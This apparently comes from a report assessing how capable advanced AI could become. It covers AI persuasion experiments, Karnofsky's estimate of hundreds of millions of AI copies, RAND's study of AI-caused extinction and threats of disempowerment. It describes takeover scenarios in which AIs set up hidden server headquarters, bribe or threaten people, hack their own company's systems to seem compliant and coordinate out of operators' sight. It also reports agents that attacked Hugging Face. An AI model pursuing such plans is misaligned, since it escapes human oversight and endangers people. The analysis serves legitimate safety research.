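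| If AI improves on the best humans as much as... | AI's highest score | Average probability it gives the event |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets improved on simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| The best human team improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The best chess programs improved on the best players | 85 | 62% |

The table doesn't measure the ceiling. Alexander picked the comparisons because they were available, and he says some of the conversions are rough calculations he did with help from AI. But the estimates do show that AI could be clearly the best forecaster in the world and still be far from clairvoyant.

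An advantage of a few percentage points can still be worth a lot to someone who uses it often. The casino in the roulette example profits from an average edge of 2.7% because it takes the same bet thousands of times. A misaligned AI that traded shares could profit in the same way. It would gain much less from the same edge if its plan depended on one gamble it could not repeat.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

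The evidence on persuasion is better, because researchers ran large experiments to compare AI with the best humans they could recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The figures below show how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than that chat did.

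| Persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 | About 13 |

Every human debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No human did better than the AI average once Hackenburg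 and colleagues allowed for luck. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

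Almost all of this effect wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment, which had taken place about four and a half months earlier, received another £1, and neither kind of conversation detectably affected how much they gave this time. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, or get them to do something irreversible soon after the conversation.

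### Where the advantage comes from

The AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the coached debaters, and began its reply in under a second, while they took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views. Whether the claims were true hardly mattered, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied.

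This is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's view that speed is irrelevant outside a few special tasks. Telling the Future says that speed helps in forecasting too, since an AI can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the AI was no more persuasive, sentence for sentence, than a good debater. They also admit they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. But a misaligned AI would have no reason to slow down to human speed, so an assessment of what it could do to people has to take its speed into account.

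The same result suggests that adding more claims might not increase the advantage much further. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each equal gain required multiplying that number by the same factor. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If the pattern continued, adding another four would take about 114 claims in the same conversation, and most people would stop reading before then. An AI could still become more persuasive in some other way, such as by choosing the one claim that mattered most to a particular listener. The experiments show that champion debaters are below the ceiling for this task, but not how far below.

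### Persuading people against their own interests

None of these experiments tested Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion. Changing one's mind about a government policy in an anonymous survey has no consequences for the respondent, and people often give to charity without an AI's help. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in 2025, before the donation experiment, about an earlier study in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that the study was weak evidence about whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous. Their prediction therefore still stands, but they have lost one reason for it, because the coached debaters should have kept up if people were close to the limit of persuasion in general.

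Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation. They observe that being much more intelligent than a dog or a small child doesn't help much when you want to take away its bone or toy. Their example fits cases where the target knows exactly what they want to keep, but it fits fraud less well, because fraud works by changing what people believe. A pensioner who transfers her savings to a "safe account" thinks she is protecting them. The criminal doesn't have to persuade her to act against her interests, and criminals with no special intelligence commit such frauds every day. The finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones is more relevant to this kind of manipulation than the donations are.

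A direct test would be hard to run because researchers cannot ethically trick people into handing over their savings or helping someone sabotage a laboratory. Results from experiments with stakes low enough to be ethical may not hold when the stakes are high. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants and communicated with them only in text. A bank clerk might ignore a strange request from an unknown account but be less careful with an assistant that had given her good advice for two years, a situation the experiments did not cover.

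Kapoor and Narayanan's best remaining reply is that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Barak and Edelman say much the same. The persuasion experiments did not test that comparison. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, and they did not study listeners who had an AI assistant to check the claims. Such an assistant could check 37 claims about as fast as the persuader could make them, and point out the false ones. That would remove much of the persuader's speed advantage, provided the assistant was honest and was not a copy of the persuading system.

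## A large population of AIs with human-level skill

Suppose Kapoor and Narayanan are right, and no AI ever becomes much better than a trained person at forecasting, persuasion or anything else. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could still overpower humanity because there could be so many of them. He asks readers to imagine skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as we are, who want to bring down our civilisation but can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and that we should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason.

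Karnofsky starts from the premise that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether the AIs could succeed. He does not try to show that AIs would want to do this, so someone can accept his arithmetic and still doubt that anything like it will happen.

### Where the 300 million copies come from

A developer has to train an AI only once, but training takes far more computing than running the finished system. When training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run a great many copies. To estimate how many, Karnofsky used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which takes the human brain as a guide to how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumed that training takes about 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer.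 The computing that went into training would therefore be enough for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of work, or roughly 300 million copies running for a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took, because 10³⁰ is a total rather than a speed. If the training took a year, the same hardware could run 317 million copies at a time. If it took three months, the hardware must be four times as fast and could run almost 1.3 billion.

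Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

### Are the inputs realistic?

Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates in ways that increase the number of copies. Karnofsky says in a footnote that 10¹⁴ is about a tenth of her estimate for running the system, and that 10³⁰ is about ten times the computing she expected to be available for training in 2036, the date he assumed. With her figures for both, the number of copies falls from 317 million to about 3 million. But he also says that her central assumptions as a whole would give a larger population at a later date, because they require more computing for training. A developer that needs more computing to create the first human-level AI can run more copies of it as soon as it is ready.

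Real AI systems now provide a better check on Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) operations per second than the brain does. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. To finish such a task in an hour, it would need between 3 trillion and 170 trillion operations per second. Karnofsky's figure is towards the top of this range, so it is reasonable and may even be too high, at least for the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

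Karnofsky's figure for training, 10³⁰ operations, is far beyond what any developer could manage today. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that these chips performed about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, the training would take 274 years. The same estimate implies that one H100 could run about 2.4 of Karnofsky's copies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), all the AI chips in the world are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, enough for 48 million copies. Running 317 million copies would take between six and seven times as many chips.

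That gap could close well before 2036. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment by a factor of 2.5. Together, those rates would close the gap in less than two years. But Epoch AI points out that annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion, so speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

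### How many AIs could run now?

Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents (AIs that carry out multi-step tasks) were running at once on one of its internal platforms. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's population, though it excludes agents running anywhere else.

Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's hardware could replace on tasks that AI can already do. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of about 80 million people if each of its tokens accomplished as much as a human one. An estimate based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. But when it divided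 OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, it got only about 100,000.

Jason Li made a newer estimate in October 2026 for Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, calculating how many agents could fit in the specialised memory of all the AI chips shipped through 2027.

| Hardware | AIs it could run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's in 2025, compared with human brains | 100,000 | Epoch AI |
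| OpenAI's in 2025, compared with human work | 7 million | Epoch AI |
| All AI chips shipped through 2027, using leading models | 33 to 171 million | Epoch AI |
| The hardware that trains the first human-level AI | About 300 million | Karnofsky |

Li's estimate rises to billions for efficient open models, which anyone can download. Karnofsky's number therefore looks plausible for the whole world within a few years, but much less plausible for one developer. The difference matters because many companies and governments, some of them rivals, own the world's chips.

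### What copying and speed add

A hospital that wants a thousand more heart surgeons has to train a thousand people, which takes more than a decade. An AI developer can train one specialist, make a thousand copies and switch them off when the work runs out. Genewein and colleagues note that the developer can also back up an AI, restore it after a failure or move it to another computer. Identical copies can share what they learn, including the raw adjustments each one makes while learning. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that a system may learn less from a record of another's decisions than from making decisions itself.

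These advantages matter more if people owe their power to accumulated culture, as one reader of Bostrom's book suggested. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), and also attributes much of human power to cooperation. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean.

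Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than a person would not outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. This is a good argument against expecting one clever machine to take over the world, but it also supports Karnofsky's argument, because his AIs would be numerous enough to form something like a society of their own. Grace also guesses that AIs would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing recorded knowledge.

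Extra workers do not speed up every task. If 5% of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, N workers can finish it at most

1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / N)

times as fast as one worker. That is never more than 20, even with 300 million workers. An AI that thinks 50 times faster can get through the consecutive steps 50 times faster too, as long as they consist of thinking. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its computing power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also expects copies to be fast. *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his prediction that developers will be able to reuse training hardware to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

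Copies may also repeat each other's mistakes. If a thousand engineers check a bridge design, one may notice a flaw the others missed, but a thousand copies of one engineer might all miss it. The judgement of 300 million copies would therefore vary less than that of 300 million people.

### Would the AIs be on the same side?

Copying an AI also copies its flaws, so every copy of a misaligned model might have the same goal. Whether the copies would cooperate depends on what that goal is. Copies that each wanted the highest possible reward for themselves would be rivals, while those that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to care which of them made the paperclips. Karnofsky's scenario depends on a goal more like the paperclip one, or on some bargain that gets rivals to cooperate.

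AIs from different developers might have little in common. Grace imagines a world in which some AIs direct traffic, others make films and others try to maximize Walmart's profits. They make plans and compete, but none tries anything as drastic as seizing control of the world, because they were not designed to pursue their goals at any cost. Some of those goals might conflict with people's interests without giving the AIs a common cause.

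Grace also compares AIs to corporations, which pursue goals that differ from society's and can do far more than any individual. The usual argument for AI catastrophe seems to apply to them too, yet few people expect a corporation to wipe out humanity. A reader replied that a corporation's employees often work against each other, that they can refuse to do something terrible, and that large conspiracies tend to leak. Copies of one AI might not have these weaknesses. The reply is persuasive, but as Grace says, anyone who makes it has to add those differences to the usual argument, which then needs more than the claim that AIs would be capable and have the wrong goals.

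Karnofsky said little about how AIs would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. There is now evidence that AIs can work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (2026), OpenAI trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Hundreds of agents had also organised themselves into teams, without being told to, during the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

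It no longer seems safe to assume that copies of one model would be bad at teamwork, but Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink and that outsiders might trick agents trained to be collaborative. An AI that wanted to conspire with an AI at another company would have a similar problem, because it would have to find out what the other AI wanted without knowing whether an investigator was writing the replies.

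### Could they keep it secret?

A large population makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose each AI that knows about a plot has a one in a million chance of giving it away. If a thousand know, the plot stays secret with a probability of 99.9%. If 300 million know, the probability is about 1 in 10¹³⁰. This calculation assumes that each AI leaks independently, which might be wrong for copies. A situation that makes one copy confess could make many confess, and if one copy would never confess, the other copies might not either.

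Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require all the AIs to plot in advance. He compares them to a population before a revolution, most of whom behave until they see a chance to win together. He expects some warning signs, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that these would persuade the whole world to stop using AI. However, the AIs would find it harder to coordinate than he suggests. Revolutionaries can see a crowd gathering in the square, while AIs would need a signal that reached the right systems without their operators noticing.

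### Who controls the computers?

The AIs would depend on hardware that belongs to people. Grace adds that AIs might have no property, pay or legal rights, so the profits from their work would go to their owners. People might also avoid giving AIs important jobs because they could not tell whether to trust them. A human genius who could not own anything, sign a contract or leave the office would have trouble gaining power.

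Karnofsky thinks AIs could get around this by setting up a "headquarters", property where they could run computers without fear of a shutdown. They might use bribes, threats or promises to recruit people to rent the servers. They might also break into their own company's systems so that they appeared to be doing their assigned work. From the headquarters they could earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons, until attacking them became too dangerous.

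He says that a relatively modest property could house a huge population of AIs, but the size needed depends heavily on their efficiency. At 10¹⁴ operations per second each, a million copies would need about 415,000 H100s, nearly as many as OpenAI was using to run its models in 2025. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 290 megawatts, which the electricity company would certainly notice. At 3 trillion operations per second each, the low end of the range for GPT-5, the copies would need only about 12,000 chips, which a front company could plausibly rent.

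Limiting the number of AIs would not necessarily help. If people built human-level AI but ran very few copies, much of the world's hardware would be available to any AI that escaped. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit people to rent more servers. The security of ordinary data centres therefore matters as much as the number of AIs developers choose to run.

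### How people and other AIs would respond

Karnofsky argues that if AIs cooperated with each other against humans, only the total strength of each side would matter. The balance of power that many people expect to protect them, in which a company or government uses its own AIs to resist anyone else's, would then not help. This follows from his premise, but it requires AIs with different owners to cooperate against humans. If half the world's AIs worked faithfully for people, humans would also have a large population of AI copies on their side.

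Rivalry between states could hinder or help misaligned AIs. A government that suspected a rival's AIs of taking over a data centre might sabotage the data centre or cut off its supplies without waiting for proof. But fear of the same treatment would give each government a reason to move its most advanced AI into a fortified site with its own power supply and a small, secretive staff. Misaligned AIs at such a site would have a secure base without having to deceive anyone to get it.

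Even willing employers could not quickly put hundreds of millions of new AI workers to use. A shipping company that suddenly gained a million clerks would have no work for most of them. AIs could manage one another, but new products would still need factories, tests and often a regulator's approval. These delays would give people time to learn how AIs misbehave before the AIs had much physical power.

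Grace argues that the outcome depends on how much thinking AIs do in total and how much of it they devote to gaining power for themselves. If they could divert 1% of their effort without anyone noticing, Karnofsky's 317 million copies would divert the work of about 3 million people, more than any employer has on its payroll. Epoch AI's 7 million would divert the work of 70,000, fewer than worked on the Manhattan Project. If AIs remained a small share of the world's thinkers for several decades, people would have a long time to get used to smaller attempts at seizing power.

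Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that existing work answers Grace's objections or that slight changes to the argument avoid them. One such change is to assume the AIs keep improving, since a takeover that is impossible for the first human-level systems may be possible for later ones. But human defences would improve too, partly with the help of AI. Whether people would stay ahead depends on how fast each side improved, which can't be determined from Karnofsky's arithmetic or Grace's objections.

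The number of copies undermines one common reason for feeling safe, which is that an AI might be no more persuasive than the best human debaters. Those debaters can hold only one conversation at a time, so an AI with the same skill could reach more people in an afternoon than all of them could in their lifetimes. A population of such AIs would still share some of its members' limits. All 300 million copies together could not predict where Heninger's pinball will be after twelve bounces, or find out in a week whether a drug works over ten years. But many of a person's limits come from a shortage of time, attention and colleagues, and copying removes those shortages for as long as the AIs have chips to run on and a reason to work together.

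## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

Even many AIs working well together would still need some physical way to harm people. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined several possibilities in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All three were researchers at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

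In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Vermeer, who described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, says his team was sceptical. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. The team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers, so it decided to work out in detail how extinction might happen.

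### Looking for a counterexample

The team initially hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so they tried to construct one.

The RAND researchers defined extinction as the end of the species, so the collapse of civilisation did not count. This standard is hard to meet, because Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 1.7 million.

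The RAND researchers studied nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard these as existential risks. All three were among the six hazards that RAND (2024) had assessed for the US Department of Homeland Security, along with supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, and AI itself. Choosing familiar threats helped because scientists already know a fair amount about how much damage each could do.

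### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are not enough warheads to target everyone or to contaminate all the farmland. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team considered three ways an AI might start such a war. A government might give the AI a role in launch decisions, or the AI might deceive the people who make those decisions or break into the control systems.

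That conclusion depends on the weapons that exist now. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel covered by The Debrief that today's weapons probably could not cause human extinction, but that if a country really wanted to, it could build an arsenal that plausibly would.

The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer says they judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who maintained its computers and power supply had died. The Sociable quotes the team as saying it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but also could not "rule out the possibility".

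Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can produce greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer says that enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The amount required would weigh less than the plastic people make each year. The Sociable notes that, in the report, the team called this kind of malicious geoengineering "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. But they could not say how an AI would be instrumental in it. To attempt it, an AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitoring.

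Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about and could not happen by accident in any of these scenarios, but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it. This is compatible with some very alarming forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate depends on how capable he expects AI to become as well as on the difficulty Vermeer describes, and a superintelligence might be able to overcome that difficulty.

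### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer and colleagues identified four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would need the objective of causing extinction and control of physical systems that could do it, such as chemical plants. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. They argue that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but they think somebody could plausibly build one that had all four, perhaps unintentionally.

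Multiplying the chances of the four requirements could underestimate the chance that an AI meets them all, because they may not be independent. If each had a 10% chance of being true of some future AI, and the four were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If the same breakthrough brought all four, the chance would still be 10%. An AI clever enough to run chemical plants, for example, might also be good at deceiving people and designing robots. Since a superintelligence is by definition better than people at almost everything, the three abilities on the list would probably arrive together. The objective might not come with them, because intelligence does not determine a system's goals.

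Operating without people looks like the hardest of the three abilities today. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". But to operate without people, an AI would need robots that could repair power stations and make replacement computer chips, and these are much harder to build than robots that can walk around a warehouse.

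### What the list leaves out

Even if its list is incomplete, the study is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a hostile AI could kill everyone simply by launching nuclear missiles. It also helps people decide what to protect. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help against human attackers too.

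But even if these three methods are each very hard, extinction would be very hard only if there are no easier methods. An attacker needs just one that works. Suppose an AI had a 1% chance of succeeding with each of the three, and the chances were independent. Its overall chance would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With another twenty such methods, it would be 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the number of methods missing from the list matters as well as the difficulty of those on it.

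The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three fields. It also accused the team of trying to predict what something vastly smarter than they are would do. This accusation seems unfair to their work on each threat, because the damage from a nuclear explosion does not depend on who caused it. But it is a fair objection to any general conclusion about what AI could do, since that requires a view about which other methods it might find.

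An AI could also combine methods, as Vermeer and colleagues acknowledged. If two disasters each spared one person in 10,000, either one alone would leave about 830,000 survivors. If surviving the first made no difference to anyone's chances in the second, only about 83 people would survive both. Multiplying the survival rates this way probably exaggerates the danger, since a village remote enough to escape one disaster might escape the other for the same reason. But the combination could still leave far fewer survivors than either disaster alone. The team also warned that a population large enough to recover might be too weakened to survive the next natural catastrophe.

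The study's biggest gap concerns time, because many of its obstacles come from the AI having to act secretly or finish before the electricity fails. An AI that already controlled the world's governments and industry would not have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors. It could build all the robots it needed before harming anyone, then spend centuries searching for isolated communities. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that once people had lost control, an AI whose goal was human extinction could achieve it "by any means and over any timespan". If so, the most important obstacles are those that would stop an AI from taking control.

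### Means that nobody can list

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think adding items to the list would not solve the problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence could use strategies no human can anticipate, based on science we do not yet understand. According to Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they compare humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The regiment's officers could have imagined better muskets and faster horses, but not guided missiles.

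Experts listing possible threats can miss the most important one, even when they look only a few years ahead. A committee asked in 1930 to list the ways of destroying a city could not have properly assessed the atomic bomb, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. A superintelligence that did decades of research in a year might similarly make any current list of ways AI could cause human extinction obsolete.

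The comparison with 1825 leaves out production, though. A modern army's power comes from two centuries of building factories as well as two centuries of ideas. An engineer who travelled back to 1825 with the plans for a tank would need better steel, an oil refinery and hundreds of trained workers before he could build and run one. The army of the day would have plenty of time to stop him.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond, according to Kraus, that a superintelligence would save time by running simulations and extracting everything it could from existing data. It would design its technology with enough margin to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could speed up research greatly. But he doubts that it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was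 only moderately superhuman. He also points out that billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AIs, might be trying to stop it.

The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then becomes superintelligent, invents those tiny factories and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. Kraus observes that many of Sable's successes depend on poor security or on researchers ignoring warning signs, so the story also suggests ways to stop a real AI. Vermeer's list has the same benefit, because precautions against known methods can stop an AI that needs to use one of them before it becomes powerful enough to invent others.

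The end of the story also gives reason to doubt that an AI would need to aim for extinction to cause it. An AI that covered the world's farmland with solar panels could starve everyone without wanting them dead, much as people have driven other species to extinction by clearing the forests where they lived. Vermeer and colleagues limited their claim about intention to the three scenarios they examined, where it is plausible, but it does not hold for an AI that only wanted the land.

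### Can anyone test a claim about unknown technology?

Sceptics can reasonably complain that someone who appeals to unknown methods can never be proved wrong. If a chemist proves that one kind of tiny factory could not work, the believer can say that a superintelligence would find something else. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's critique similarly said that the first step should be to name a strategy an AI could use.

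People can at least examine a specific scenario. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that a superintelligent AI might trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making such a virus is like building with Lego without instructions. He said that one mistake in the order or the conditions can ruin everything, and that designing drugs would otherwise be very easy. His reply gives a reason to expect many failures, but these may not stop an AI that could learn from them. Larsen could now try to estimate how many attempts an AI would get before someone noticed.

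Khlaaf is right that "it would find a way" is not evidence. Soares told Scripps News that the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies, and the possibility of unknown technology cannot justify that much confidence by itself. But a claim that can't be tested today may still be true, and the claim that the list includes every dangerous method is just as hard to test.

The RAND team's hypothesis has a similar problem, because it is about what people can describe. If an AI killed everyone with a technology that nobody could have imagined, the hypothesis would have been correct until then. The team could refute it by finding a good enough scenario, but failing to find one would be as much evidence of the limits of their imagination as of the limits of AI.

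Observers can make some progress by checking whether existing AIs use methods their developers did not foresee. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is good evidence that AIs can come up with plans their operators do not want or expect. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because breaking into computers is a familiar method that anyone listing an AI's options would include. An AI that regularly invented weapons or manufacturing techniques experts had thought impossible would support their view much more strongly.

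### Extinction and disempowerment

An AI could take control of the future without killing everyone, and the Existential Risk Observatory thinks this would be far easier than causing human extinction. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the attack killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of its population of 9 million. Someone who wants to rule a country has to break its ability to resist, which usually requires killing only a small fraction of its people.

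The principle is sound, but the percentage is a poor guide to what an AI would need. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and Britain fought on after bombing killed a much larger share of its population. The Dutch regained their independence five years later because other countries had kept fighting. To disempower humanity permanently, an AI would have to win everywhere, or at least prevent anyone outside its control from ever rescuing the rest.

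Changing the outcome also changes each of the RAND team's four requirements.

| Requirement | To cause extinction in the RAND scenarios | To disempower humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Killing everyone | Any goal that control would help it achieve |
| Physical systems | Enough to reach every surviving community | Enough to defeat or deter resistance |
| Persuasion and deception | Enough to hide the plan until it is too late | Enough to keep people from regaining control |
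| Operating without people | Essential | Unnecessary while people keep doing the work |

Disempowering people rather than killing them would avoid the problem of maintenance, because the AI could have them run the power stations. But some of them might rebel or refuse to work. Persuasion alone might not be enough to prevent this, since the effect that AI had on opinions in the 2026 experiments with elite debaters had mostly worn off about ten months later. An AI might need threats, constant surveillance or a population so dependent on it that rebelling would mean going hungry.

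Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios says AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of this requires a desire to kill people or the ability to survive without them. An AI could therefore become capable of disempowering humanity well before it met all four of RAND's requirements.

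People might also give up control without an attack. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power" as AI automates the economy. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), an interview with five of the organisation's experts, Benjamin Boudreaux feared a slow catastrophe that weakens the institutions people need to live meaningful lives. He did not think it would take a superintelligence. Jonathan Welburn, also interviewed, worried that the owners of AI might end up with all the wealth and make all the decisions. He expected this to last for generations but not necessarily forever, because people could still change their policies. Such concentration would be disempowerment in the sense used here only if people lost that ability.

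One commenter accused the Existential Risk Observatory's critique of moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction. That is a good defence of the study, but it does not justify citing the study as a reason not to worry about AI, because extinction is not the only outcome worth preventing. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects a definition that equates existential catastrophe with human extinction.

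The precautions also differ by threat. Restricting dangerous gases and cutting nuclear arsenals would make it harder for an AI to kill everyone, and better pandemic surveillance would give people more warning. They would do much less to stop an AI that gained power by breaking into computers and recruiting human allies, and would help very little if people handed over control because the AI was useful.

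## The omnipotence test: a safety standard that assumes no limits

If nobody can list everything a superintelligence might do, engineers could try to build one whose safety does not depend on such a list. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard for this in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), which has designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the AI would then cause a catastrophe, he considers the design faulty. The design passes if the AI would remain aligned or fail safely, for instance by stopping to ask its users what to do.

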